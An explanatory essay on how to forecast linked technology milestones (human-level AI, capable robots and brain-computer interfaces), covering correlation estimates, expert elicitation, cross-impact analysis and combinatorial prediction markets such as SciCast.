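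Trials have been small. Neuralink has implanted its device in more than 30 people since January 2024, or about one a month. Its PRIME trial for people with paralysis has 15 participants, and its VOICE trial for people with severe speech impairment has six, according to Veeva's copies of the registry entries. *Neuralink's brain-computer interface trial recruiting in Canada* (Dominguez Cerezo) reports that up to six more participants are expected to join a Canadian trial.

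Participants can start using an implant quickly, but follow-up takes years. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* describes a man who moved a cursor with his thoughts the day after surgery and went home the same day. Syfrah, another copy of the registry, lists follow-up of up to 72 months for PRIME and 48 for VOICE. Neuralink need not finish all of this follow-up before seeking approval, but it can't have six-year safety data until participants have had the implant for that long.

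Suppose a pivotal trial starts in November 2026, recruitment takes 18 months, follow-up of the last participants takes a year, and the FDA's review takes another year. Approval would come in May 2030, even with a perfect decoder. If AI halved the time for recruitment and review, approval would come in February 2029, and the year of follow-up would make up almost half of the wait.

Regulators may also have to approve changes that seem minor. Shryock (2026) reports in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* that in August 2026 the FDA let Paradromics' participants connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate approval for each device. If companies need approval for major changes to a decoder, advances in AI could take a while to reach patients.

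### Which BCI milestones could move with AI?

AI is most likely to improve decoding accuracy, but forecasters have to choose a test that nobody has passed yet. The word error rate in the man's reading tests is already below 1%, so further AI progress can hardly affect whether a BCI reaches 99% accuracy there. A better milestone would be 99% accuracy for 20 people in free conversation at the speed of ordinary speech, 160 words per minute. AI could help a decoder learn from less data from each person, though faster speech might also need better recordings.

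FDA approval is less closely tied to AI. The first approval will probably rest on trials of existing implants, which are starting now. AI could do more for a second generation of implants in the late 2030s, by helping engineers design electrodes or by improving surgical robots.

Use by healthy people could lag by many years even if AI advances fast. Neuralink's PRIME and VOICE trials exclude healthy volunteers, so their results will not show whether a healthy person gains enough to justify brain surgery. For the man with ALS, 56 words per minute was about eight times faster than his alternatives, but most people talk much faster than that. An implant that gave healthy people some new ability could change this, but better AI might make implants less attractive if people could get the same help from a phone or headset.

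Suppose our forecaster assumes that widely used BCIs by 2040 require both a good enough decoder and success in everything else (hardware, trials, approval and demand). She gives the decoder a 90% chance if human-level AI arrives and 70% if it doesn't, and gives everything else a 12.5% chance in both cases. BCIs then have an 11.25% chance with human-level AI and 8.75% without it. If human-level AI has a 50% chance, the marginal probability of BCIs is still 10%, and the dependence ratio between the two milestones is only 1.125.

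The ratio would be higher if AI also sped up trials or increased demand. It might also be higher for headsets, which need no surgery and whose decoders have improved with scale. But a headset milestone needs a careful definition. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between picking a sentence from a list, recovering its rough meaning and transcribing its exact words, though all three produce text.

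## Can the link between two technologies be measured?

Our forecaster has so far guessed how likely robots or BCIs would be if human-level AI arrived. She could instead use data on past technologies or the judgement of experts. The data show that related technologies tend to advance together, but they don't give a number for the link between AI, robots and BCIs. Experts can estimate that number, but when researchers have checked such estimates against known answers, the errors have often been large.

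### What a technology's own history shows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied the yearly costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules, polystyrene and milk. They start from a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by about the same percentage every year, and add random shocks:

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock

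Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and K is the typical size of a shock. For solar modules, μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15, so costs fall by about 10% in an average year, but a 5% rise is not unusual. This is a random walk, so the shocks are permanent. After a bad year, costs continue from their new level and do not return to the old trend, so forecasts are less certain for years further ahead.

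Farmer and Lafond tested the model by picking a past year, estimating μ and K from the five yearly changes before it, and forecasting costs up to 20 years ahead. They did this 6,391 times. The average squared error was about twice what the model predicted assuming each year's shock was independent of the last.

The match was much better when the model allowed for autocorrelation, meaning that one year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another. In this version, 0.63 of each year's shock carries over into the next year's change, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next.

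Both 0.63 and 0.45 relate the cost of solar modules in one year to their cost in the next. They are not correlations between two technologies, so using them to link AI to robots would be a mistake. Even for a single technology they are uncertain. Most of the series are too short to give a useful estimate, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all 53 technologies. A weighted average of the separate estimates gives 0.25 instead of 0.63. Some of the autocorrelation may also come from averaging costs over each year.

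### When will one technology overtake another?

Farmer and Lafond also use their model to compare two technologies. The probability that technology A will be cheaper than technology B in a given year is

Φ(expected gap / standard deviation of the gap)

where the gap is the logarithm of B's cost minus the logarithm of A's, and Φ is the area under the normal curve, as before. The expected gap starts at today's value and changes each year by the difference between the two trends. To get the variance of the gap, Farmer and Lafond add the variances of the two cost forecasts, which is correct only if the two costs are independent.

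In the paper's example, solar modules compete with an imaginary technology that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose costs have no trend. With its costs falling 10% a year, solar needs about 11 years to catch up, so the probability that it is cheaper reaches 50% in 2024. If the rival's costs are as volatile as solar's, the formula gives solar a 71% chance of being cheaper in 2033.

Suppose instead that the yearly shocks to the two technologies have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both depend on the price of silicon. The variance of the gap halves, because a shock that hits both costs equally does not change the gap. Solar's chance of being ahead in 2033 rises to 78%, while its chance in 2024 stays at 50%. A shared driver therefore matters for forecasts that both technologies will succeed and also for forecasts of which will be ahead, where it has the different effect of making the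 favourite more likely to win.

The study does not estimate any such correlation. Farmer and Lafond mention that hard drives and transistors improve for physically unrelated reasons but are tightly coupled because computers need both.

### Links between fields in patent data

Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, measured links between technologies directly, using nearly 10 million US patents from 1836 to 2017. They sorted the patents into about 650 fields by official classification code, then used citations to measure how much each field draws on the others. If 20% of the citations in field A's patents in a given year go to field B's patents, the link from A to B has a weight of 0.2. The link from B to A can be much weaker, since B's patents may rarely cite A's.

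Fields that cited fast-growing fields tended to grow fast too, where growth means the change in the number of new patents per year. This correlation almost disappeared when Pichler and colleagues rewired the citations at random 1,000 times. With the actual citations, the correlation was stronger for growth over ten years than over one, and it has tended to increase over time.

They explain this with a model in which a field's long-run growth depends partly on its own research and partly on the growth of the fields it cites. In one of their examples, research effort grows by 2% a year in one field and 5% in another. If neither field uses the other's knowledge, their knowledge also grows by 2% and 5%. If each draws equally on both fields, the rates become 2.75% and 4.25%. If research effort in the slower field then grows by 4% a year instead of 2%, its knowledge grows by 4.25% a year. The other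 field's knowledge grows by 4.75%, even though its own research effort still grows by 5%.

Links of this kind also improved forecasts. Pichler and colleagues fitted their model to data up to 2002, predicted the number of patents in each field for every year from 2003 to 2017, and compared the results with standard forecasts that treat each field separately. They measured improvement as the fall in percentage error, so if the standard forecast is wrong by 70% and theirs by 50%, the gain is 20 percentage points.

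| | Without neighbours' future growth | With neighbours' future growth |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | about 20% | 28% |
| Highest average gain in any year | not stated | about 63% (2009) |
| Fields with more accurate forecasts on average | 63% | 86% |
| Fields with significantly worse forecasts | 18% | 6% |

Only the first column describes forecasts that someone could have made in 2002. The second assumes the forecaster already knows how fast the neighbouring fields will grow. Its forecasts are no help in practice, but they resemble conditional probabilities because they show how much a forecaster could learn about one field from progress in others. Some of that gain may have little to do with links between particular fields, since the neighbours' growth also reflects whether patenting in general has sped up.

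### Why patents are a poor guide to milestone dates

Turning the citation links between AI, robotics and BCIs into a correlation is difficult, partly because a patent count measures how much inventors file, while a milestone depends on whether something works, gets approval or sells. A field could double its patents without getting any closer to a reliable household robot. Pichler and colleagues say that researchers still need to find out how patenting translates into lower costs, and a forecaster would then also have to link lower costs to a milestone.

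The model also uses a fixed list of fields, so it ignores the emergence of breakthrough technologies, which are what our forecaster cares about. The data end in 2017, before large language models. They can also miss major AI advances, since companies can make these by training bigger models without patenting much. The classes are also broad. One covers diagnosis, surgery and identification together, and research in it benefits other fields more than research in any other class does. But this class includes a huge range of medical technology, so the result may not hold for brain implants.

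The patent study is still good evidence against assuming independence by default. If fields that draw on each other's knowledge usually grow together, a forecaster needs a reason to treat AI and robotics as unrelated. But she can't use the study to work out whether the dependence ratio for her two milestones is 1.1 or 2.

### Asking experts for a correlation

Where there is no suitable data, a forecaster can ask people who know the field how closely two technologies are linked. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six ways of asking in two experiments, using pairs of quantities whose true correlations could be calculated. According to a review, *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), the participants were MBA students with some basic training in statistics, and the pairs included height and weight,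 individual shares, and shares and stock indices.

| Method | Example of a question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | What is the correlation between height and weight? | Most accurate, with no tendency to give inconsistent answers |
| Verbal scale | How strong is the relationship, from 1 (very strong negative) to 7 (very strong positive)? | Good accuracy and consistency |
| Concordance | One person is taller than another. How likely is it that the taller person is also heavier? | Reasonably accurate, rarely inconsistent |
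| Conditional percentile | A person is at the 90th percentile for height. What percentile would you expect for weight? | Less accurate than asking for the correlation |
| Conditional probability | A person is taller than average. How likely is it that the person is also heavier than average? | Fourth for accuracy, among the worst for consistency |
| Joint probability | How likely is it that a person is in the bottom 30% for both height and weight? | Least accurate, often implying impossible correlations |

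Asking participants directly for the correlation worked best. They also found it easier than the other methods, and their answers varied less. Experience with the quantities and training in the method both helped somewhat.

This result is less useful for technology forecasts because the students had seen many people of different heights and weights, while nobody has seen many futures with and without human-level AI. The concordance question also makes little sense for a one-off event, because it requires drawing two cases from a population. And "correlation" is ambiguous when the outcomes are yes or no, as we saw with the different meanings of 0.7.

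Conditional probabilities ranked fourth, but they may also suit our forecaster better than that. The experimenters had to convert each answer into a correlation before scoring it, whereas she can put a conditional probability straight into the chain rule. She does have to check that her answers are consistent. If she gives human-level AI a probability of 0.5 and robots 0.3, she can't also set the probability of robots given AI at 0.7, because the probability of both would then be 0.35, above the Fréchet upper bound of 0.3. Werner and colleagues report that Moskowitz and Sarin greatly reduced such errors in 1983 by giving experts a table of joint probabilities. For two milestones, the table has four boxes: both, neither, and each one alone.

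### Later tests are less encouraging

The direct question has not always performed best in later experiments. Revie, Bedford and Walls compared five methods in 2010, using pairs such as the life expectancy of men and women in the same country. According to Werner and colleagues, the most accurate method was to ask experts how their forecast of one quantity would change if they learned the value of the other, which is close to asking for a conditional probability. The worst was to ask how much their uncertainty would shrink. Many of the answers to that question implied a zero or negative correlation, although every true correlation was positive.

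Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, tested 14 graduate students and researchers on the relationship between power-station emissions and air pollution in Alabama. One method was to estimate a correlation and then the ratios of other correlations to it, and the other was to estimate conditional probabilities. Each method covered two data sets, one generated from a model of the real measurements and one in which the experimenters had changed the correlations.

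| | Realistic data | Altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation and ratios | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Conditional probabilities | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The numbers are average errors in the estimated correlations. Asking about correlations was clearly better only when the data made physical sense, which suggests that participants relied on their knowledge of how pollution works. Relying on prior knowledge in this way might mislead forecasters about a new technology that behaves differently from earlier ones.

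The average error over all the tests was about 0.4, even though participants had received the data a week earlier. If the true latent correlation among our forecaster's three milestones were 0.3, an expert making an error that large might say 0.7, which would double the joint probability from 0.039 to 0.079. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of the experiment's questions involved several variables at once and would have been harder than a question about one pair.

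People who gave good forecasts of single quantities were not necessarily good at judging the dependence between them. Forecasting platforms mostly score people on separate questions, so a forecaster can have an excellent record on both AI and robots without any particular skill at judging how the two are linked.

### How to get better judgements

The simplest remedy is to average several estimates. Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding experts and adding methods can both make estimates of correlations more accurate, though each addition helps less than the one before. A forecaster could ask several people for a conditional probability, a joint probability and a verbal rating, and investigate when the answers disagree. Averaging won't remove an error that all the experts share, such as a belief that BCIs will advance as quickly as software.

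How she presents the problem may also matter. Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer found in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect* that people choosing investments ignored correlation when they read a description of the joint probabilities, but took it into account when they drew sample outcomes one at a time. She could similarly show experts 20 simulated futures, some with both AI and robots and some with only one, and ask whether the mixture looks right.

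This method is less reliable for early deadlines. In *The Perception of Dependence, Investment Decisions, and Stock Prices*, participants seemed to count how often two shares moved together, and they overlooked correlation that came from rare extreme movements. If very early AI would bring very early robots, the link might appear in only one or two of the 20 futures. An expert who judged the sample by counting could easily miss it.

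Experts can also say how unsure they are about the correlation. *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations* (2017) describes a group exercise in which experts give a distribution of possible correlations instead of a single number, with a concordance question as feedback. Researchers can then update the distribution with data. For technologies with almost no data, the result would stay close to the experts' original opinion, but a forecaster could still see whether the experts considered correlations of 0.1 and 0.6 almost equally plausible.

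### A survey that found no correlation

Surveys of AI researchers seem to offer an easier way to measure the link, because they already contain many people's dates for several milestones. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey, conducted mostly in late 2019, of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents said when they expected human-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that could together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Each also gave dates for three of 22 more specific milestones, such as folding laundry, assembling LEGO or writing a bestseller.

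Zhang and colleagues tested whether people who expected human-level AI sooner also expected the other milestones sooner. They found no significant relationship in 782 forecasts from 266 respondents. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed, was 0.695 in one analysis and 0.785 in another. Both analyses used the same forecasts and differed only in how they adjusted for variation between milestones, so the second adds little evidence to the first.

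Two sets of forecasts can be correlated even when an analysis finds no significant relationship between them. In the first analysis, respondents who put human-level AI twice as many years away put the other milestones about 5% further away on average. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% nearer to 31% further, which rules out a close match between the two sets of dates but not a modest link. Each respondent dated only three milestones, and answers about human-level AI depended heavily on the question's wording. Both add noise that makes a link harder to find. The analysis also combines robot tasks with purely mental ones, so weak links for the other tasks could hide a strong link for laundry folding.

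### Disagreement between people is not dependence between outcomes

Even in a precise survey, a correlation across respondents would have shown only whether people who are optimistic about one milestone are also optimistic about another. Our forecaster needs the dependence within one expert's beliefs, which is how Werner and colleagues define dependence. The two can differ completely, as these four imaginary forecasters show.

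| Forecaster | AI | Robots | Both | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Carla | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| David | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Anna is more optimistic than Ben about both technologies, so surveying them would show a positive correlation, even though each thinks the milestones are independent. Carla and David both believe that capable robots will arrive only if human-level AI does, which is a strong positive dependence. But Carla is more optimistic about AI and David about robots, so surveying them would show a negative correlation.

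Disagreement does create dependence for a forecaster who doesn't know whom to believe. If our forecaster trusts Anna and Ben equally, her probability is 0.5 for AI, 0.35 for robots and 0.25 for both. Multiplying the first two gives only 0.175. The reason is the same as for the mystery coin. If AI arrives, Anna was probably right, and she also expects robots. A forecaster who combines several people's opinions should therefore ask each of them for a joint probability and average the answers, instead of averaging the marginal probabilities and multiplying them.

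The survey result is relevant to this second kind of dependence. If researchers who expect human-level AI early are not much more optimistic about other milestones, uncertainty about which researcher to trust adds little to the link between human-level AI and those milestones. But each of those researchers could still believe that the milestones are strongly linked, and the survey included no question about this.

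### Why a few milestones can't settle the question

Our forecaster may learn little about the link by waiting to see whether both technologies arrive. Suppose human-level AI and capable robots each have a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and she is deciding between independence and a latent correlation of 0.7. The probability that both arrive by then is 0.25 under independence and 0.373 with the correlation, so seeing both arrive would favour the correlation by a factor of only 1.5. If she initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, she should then give the correlation a 60% chance.

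To reach odds of 20 to 1, she would need about 24 such pairs on average, even if the correlation really were 0.7. If she were comparing independence with a correlation of 0.3, she would need about 160. The pairs would also have to be independent of each other and have similar correlations. AI, robots and BCIs provide only three pairs, and each pair shares a technology with the other two.

Adding more milestones from the same period helps less than it seems to, because the period provides only one observation of how fast a shared driver, such as computing power, grew. Zhang and colleagues report that respondents to a 2016 survey expected about four of its AI milestones to be reached by the start of 2022, and that two were, a difference within the range of chance. If the count had been too low to explain by chance, the respondents might have been too optimistic about each milestone separately,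 or slow growth in a shared driver might have delayed them all.

### What longer records could add

Yearly measurements contain more information than a yes-or-no milestone. A forecaster could use time horizons or training compute for AI, success rates on a fixed set of tasks for robots, and word error rates or the number of electrodes for BCIs. She should compare the differences between actual and expected progress in each series, not the levels, because any two technologies that improve steadily will have highly correlated levels even if they are unrelated. Pichler and colleagues studied growth instead of patent totals for a similar reason.

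She would still need many years of data. If 15 years of surprises showed a correlation of 0.3, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.25 to 0.70. With 100 independent observations, it would run from 0.11 to 0.47. Monthly measurements might not solve this, because a shared driver such as investment may change so slowly that twelve monthly figures contain little more information than one yearly figure. Links in the patent data were weakest over single years, so short-term surprises could also understate the dependence that matters for a forecast to 2040.

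The existing records are short. METR's time horizons go back only to 2019, and nearly all the data on AI and robots predate GPT-6 Astra, so they would miss most of the effect of any threshold that model passed.

A more promising approach is to pool many technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did to estimate their single value for autocorrelation. Researchers could take dozens of pairs of past technologies, calculate how strongly the surprises in each pair were correlated, and see whether pairs with more citations between them had higher correlations. Our forecaster would then have a typical correlation for closely related fields and another for distant ones. She would still have to judge which pairs most resemble AI and robots, or AI and BCIs, and whether AI that does research itself will link other technologies more tightly than transistors or plastics did.

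## How have forecasters of converging technologies handled dependence?

Forecasters have predicted linked technologies for decades without knowing how strongly such technologies are typically correlated. Some have simply described futures in which the technologies advance together. Others have asked experts how one event would change the chances of the rest. SciCast, a US-funded project, let thousands of people bet on such links.

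### Stories of convergence

In December 2001, the US National Science Foundation and Department of Commerce held a workshop on nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited the resulting report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). They argued that the four fields were merging because all would come to rely on understanding and controlling matter at the nanometre scale. The report lists twenty benefits that could arrive within 10 to 20 years, including fast direct connections between brains and machines, and more useful robots.

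The list gives no probabilities for single benefits or for one benefit given another. The main condition for these benefits is that governments and companies make the right decisions and investments. Investment is therefore a shared driver, but our forecaster can't tell from this how likely brain interfaces would be if useful robots had already arrived. She could use the report as a source of possible mechanisms, such as finer electrodes made with nanotechnology, but would have to estimate the size of each effect herself.

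By 2022, when the 20 years ended, language models could write fluent text, but brain implants were still in small trials and Neuralink had not yet put its device in a person. This gap shows that the idea of convergence implies little about dates. It doesn't refute the idea, because strongly linked technologies can still arrive many years apart.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gives dates and makes them much more dependent on one another. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he extrapolates the exponential growth of computing to predict human-level AI by 2029. In his forecast, detailed brain scans help engineers build the AI. He then expects advanced AI and nanotechnology to lead, in the 2030s, to tiny robots that enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect it to computers. He kept the 2029 date in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

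Kurzweil argues from trends and does not give conditional probabilities. If we read his argument as a probability model, though, each milestone arrives when a single shared driver reaches a certain level. The latent correlation is then 1, which would raise our forecaster's joint probability from 0.015 to 0.1.

Kurzweil's forecast assumes too much dependence among AI, robotics and brain-computer interfaces. If every field follows the same curve, none can stall while the others advance. But electrodes have improved far more slowly than computers, and faster computers do little to shorten clinical trials. Kurzweil also treated detailed brain scans as a step toward AI, and developers built today's language models without them.

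### Cross-impact analysis

Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed a more explicit method, cross-impact analysis, in 1966. It began as a card game called *Future*, in which players rolled a special die to decide whether an event happened, and events already played changed the odds of later ones. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles turned it into a computer program in 1968.

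An analyst starts with a list of events, of which Gordon recommends 10 to 40. Experts give each event a starting probability, then judge how it would change if each of the other events occurred. One common version expresses these changes as multipliers on the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Our forecaster might fill in the matrix like this:

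| If this milestone arrives | Odds of AI | Odds of robots | Odds of BCIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | – | × 2 | × 1.5 |
| Capable robots | × 1.5 | – | × 1 |
| Widely used BCIs | × 1 | × 1 | – |

Robots start with a probability of 0.3, or odds of 3 to 7. If AI arrives, the odds double to 6 to 7, which is a probability of about 0.46. A computer then simulates many possible futures:

1. Pick a milestone at random, say robots, and draw a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below 0.3, robots arrive.
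2. Suppose they do. The odds of AI rise from 1 to 1 to 1.5 to 1, so its probability becomes 0.6. The probability of BCIs stays at 0.1.
3. Pick one of the two remaining milestones and decide it in the same way, using its current probability. Adjust the last one if necessary, then decide that too.
4. Record which milestones arrived, return to the starting probabilities, and repeat.

The revised probability of a milestone is the share of simulated futures in which it arrives. With enough repetitions, the results settle at these values:

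| | Starting probability | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.5 | 0.515 |
| Robots | 0.3 | 0.340 |
| BCIs | 0.1 | 0.111 |
| All three | 0.015 (the product) | 0.025 |

Estimating the probability of a rare combination takes many simulated futures. With 1,000, the estimate for all three milestones has a margin of error of about ±0.01, which is too wide to distinguish the two figures in the last row with any confidence. With 100,000, the margin shrinks to about ±0.001.

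Only part of the increase from 0.015 to 0.025 comes from dependence. The simulation also raised all three marginal probabilities, and their product is now 0.019, so the dependence ratio is only about 1.3 (0.025/0.019). The marginals should have risen only if the starting probabilities left out the effects of the other events. Analysts are supposed to ask experts for probabilities of that kind, but an expert who gives robots a 30% chance by 2040 has probably already considered that AI might arrive and help, in which case the simulation counts that help twice. If 0.3 is the overall probability and AI would raise it to 0.46, the probability of robots without AI must be about 0.14, and the matrix needs a second set of multipliers for milestones that fail to arrive.

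The result also depends on the order in which the simulation decides the events. All three milestones arrive in 3.3% of futures if it always decides AI first, but in only 1.8% if it always decides AI last, because AI's arrival can then no longer make the others more likely. Picking the order at random averages over these cases. In 1972, researchers at the Institute for the Future replaced the single period with a series of time steps, which lets analysts account for when each event happens.

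### When the stated probabilities contradict each other

The numbers in the matrix are inconsistent with the starting probabilities if an analyst treats them as conditional probabilities. The probability of robots given AI would be 0.46, which puts the chance of both at 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23. The probability of AI given robots would be 0.6, which puts the chance of both at 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. If the 0.46 is right, the probability of AI given robots has to be about 0.77.

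Simulation hides this problem. Its results are counts of simulated futures, so they always form a valid joint distribution, but they may not match the experts' estimates. In our example, robots arrive in only 40% of the simulated futures that have AI, although the forecaster entered 46%.

Experts make such errors easily because the method requires so many answers. Ten events need 90 judgements and 40 events need 1,560. Once the marginal probabilities are fixed, each pair of events has only one free number, so half of those judgements should follow from the other half. Even if every pair is consistent, there may be no joint distribution that fits all of them, as with the three coins that cannot all land on different sides.

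The wording of a question can also lead experts to contradict themselves. An expert asked how robots would affect AI may consider only cause and effect and choose a small multiplier, even if the arrival of robots would be strong evidence that AI had arrived. Analysts should instead ask, "If you learned that capable robots had arrived by 2040, how likely would it be that AI had too?"

Later versions of the method were meant to fix the contradictions. In 1972, Norman Dalkey reworked it around conditional probabilities, which made contradictions easier to check for. In 1974, Duperrin and Godet introduced SMIC, which takes experts' inconsistent answers and finds the joint distribution closest to them. For AI and robots, if the marginal probabilities stay fixed and "closest" means the smallest squared error in the probability of both, that joint probability is halfway between 0.23 and 0.18, at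 about 0.205. The probability of robots given AI is then 0.41, and that of AI given robots is 0.68.

These numbers are consistent, but the expert may not believe them. If she understood the question about AI's effect on robots but misunderstood the other one, the right answer is 0.23, and averaging moves the estimate away from it. Asking her again would be better than relying on the software.

Intelligence analysts often avoid the arithmetic by writing plus and minus signs in the matrix. They can then include things that aren't events, such as public opinion, and quickly see which factors influence many others, but they can't calculate joint probabilities from the signs.

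A Bayesian network avoids the contradictions from the start. It is a diagram in which arrows run from some events to others without forming a loop. For each event, the forecaster enters only its probabilities given the events with arrows pointing directly to it. If an arrow runs from AI to robots, she enters the probability of robots with AI and without it, then calculates the probability of AI given robots instead of guessing it. Any probabilities she enters give a valid joint distribution.

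### How SciCast linked its questions

In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the price of a bet serves as a probability. Most markets treat each question separately. Robin Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) proposed combinatorial markets, in which people could bet on any combination of outcomes and the prices would form a full joint distribution.

Hanson and colleagues at George Mason University later built two such markets with money from IARPA, a research funder for the US intelligence agencies. The first, DAGGRE, covered world events and ran from October 2011 to May 2013. The second, SciCast, opened in November 2013 and covered science and technology. Its questions included when someone would demonstrate a working graphene-based nano-antenna and whether Amazon would deliver a package by drone by the end of 2017.

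SciCast's forecasters traded with points. An automated market maker always displayed a probability, and anyone with enough points could change it. According to Laskey, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, a trader who moves a probability from p to x receives

b × ln(x/p)

points if the event happens, and b × ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. One of these amounts is always negative. The constant b sets how many points are at stake for a given change.

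A conditional trade works in the same way, but the market cancels it if the condition turns out to be false. Suppose SciCast had covered our forecaster's milestones, with AI at 0.5 and robots at 0.4 if AI arrives and 0.2 if it doesn't, so 0.3 overall. A trader who thinks AI would help robots more could raise the 0.4 to 0.5. If b is 100, the results are:

| Outcome | Trader's gain or loss |
|---|---|
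| AI and robots both arrive | +22 points |
| AI arrives but robots do not | −18 points |
| AI does not arrive | 0 |

After this trade, the overall probability of robots is 0.35, while the probability of AI is still 0.5. Laskey and colleagues point out that this logarithmic formula is the only one of its kind that leaves the condition's probability unchanged. A robotics expert can therefore bet on how AI would affect the probability of robots without also betting on when AI will arrive.

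If an AI expert now raises the probability of AI from 0.5 to 0.7, the probability of robots rises to 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41, even though nobody has traded on robots. Raising the probability of robots from 0.41 to 0.5 would in turn raise the probability of AI from 0.7 to about 0.72. George Mason University's *SciCast Crowdsources Forecasts on Science and Technology Events and Innovations* (2014) gives the example of linking cherry production to honeybee populations, so that a change in the bee forecast would also change the cherry forecast.

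SciCast also reduced the number of points traders had to set aside for conditional trades. Suppose the robotics expert had also lowered the probability of robots without AI from 0.2 to 0.15, risking 29 points. A simple market would hold back 18 + 29 = 47 points to cover both trades. But AI will either arrive or not, so only one of the trades can lose, and she can lose at most 29 points. SciCast's software detected such overlaps and let traders use the remaining points for other trades.

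### Why the network had to stay sparse

A market that allowed bets on every combination of outcomes would soon become impossible to run as questions were added. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million combinations, and 40 have about a trillion. The market maker has to keep the probabilities of these combinations consistent and check that no trader could end up with negative points in any of them.

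A Bayesian network reduces the number of probabilities required by leaving out most of the possible links between questions. Laskey and colleagues show a network of 18 SciCast questions from 2014, on subjects such as Arctic ice, sardines and invasive insects. Listing every combination of answers would take more than 200 billion probabilities, but the network needs only about 1,500.

The software groups closely related questions into overlapping clusters and passes each update from one cluster to the next. The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the largest cluster, which Laskey and colleagues call the treewidth. A cluster of five yes-or-no questions has 32 combinations of answers, while one of 50 has more than a quadrillion. Hanson reported in *We Can Do Low-Treewidth Combinatorial Prediction Markets!*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that an ordinary laptop could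 handle a thousand questions in a fraction of a second if the treewidth was ten. He acknowledged that people's best answers don't really fit into such a sparse network.

Traders could therefore make a conditional trade only if the questions involved shared a cluster. For example, the 18-question network included questions about humanity's ecological footprint and water quality, but a trader could not bet directly on how a finding about the first would affect the second. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock 2012) describes in general terms which trades leave a network's structure intact.

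In its final version, SciCast let users add missing links between questions, but required a larger minimum trade when a link would take more computing. Removing links was harder, because two questions are unlinked only if their probabilities meet the condition for independence exactly, and a trader seeking points has no reason to make them do so. Without deletions, a market could eventually have too many links to accept new ones. SciCast never had to delete links, because it removed questions once their answers were known.

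A reader of Hanson's post raised another objection. On a subject such as US elections, where almost everything is correlated, users might add links until they reached the computing limit, and the network could end up with an odd selection of links. The same could happen with AI, robots and BCIs. If users linked 20 milestones directly to each other, all 20 would form one cluster with about a million combinations. If the market also had a question about growth in computing power, and users linked each milestone only to that question, no cluster would need more than two questions. The second network is manageable, but it is accurate only if growth in computing power accounts for the dependence among the milestones.

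Combining traders' forecasts can create a link between two questions that every trader considers unrelated. Twardy (2018), in *Crowdsourcing Bayes Nets with Prediction Markets*, cites a proof that no reasonable way of combining people's beliefs preserves all the independence in a Bayesian network. Averaging Anna's and Ben's forecasts in the last section created such a link. A market that leaves out a link because no expert sees one may therefore give the wrong joint probability.

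### Did the links make forecasts more accurate?

SciCast drew 10,000 participants, who made 130,000 forecasts on 1,200 questions over 540 days, or about 240 forecasts a day, according to Twardy. Hanson noted in *Announcing*, on Overcoming Bias, that the project wasn't allowed to offer payments or prizes at launch. Laskey, Hanson and colleagues (2015) report in *SciCast* that small payments for activity later led to dramatic spikes in trading, while badges and thank-you notes did little. From November 2014 to March 2015, the project offered accuracy prizes of $2,250 each for the top 15 forecasters and $225 each for the next 135.

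The published results suggest that the market was fairly accurate. Twardy gives an average error of 0.3 for SciCast and 0.1 with prizes, based on 619 completed questions, on a scale where 0 is perfect and a coin toss scores 0.5. Prizes may not explain all of the improvement, since the questions open at that time could have been easier or closer to being settled. IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)* reports that independent testers found SciCast up to 40% more accurate than existing benchmarks, though 40% was the best result.

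These figures measure the whole market, in which better forecasters also gain points and therefore influence, so they do not show that the links helped. George Mason University's own 40% figure is even weaker evidence. It compares the method with a simple average of forecasts in a two-year test on geopolitical questions, presumably DAGGRE. But DAGGRE had no linked questions until October 2012, a year after it opened, so it was an ordinary prediction market for more than half the time it ran.

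In a 2018 experiment, Laskey and colleagues simulated 30 users making 240 trades on sports tournaments with 16 to 64 teams, and measured how long different methods took to keep track of the users' points. Their newest method took about an eighth as long as the one used in DAGGRE. It could make a larger market practical to run, but the experiment doesn't show whether forecasts would be better.

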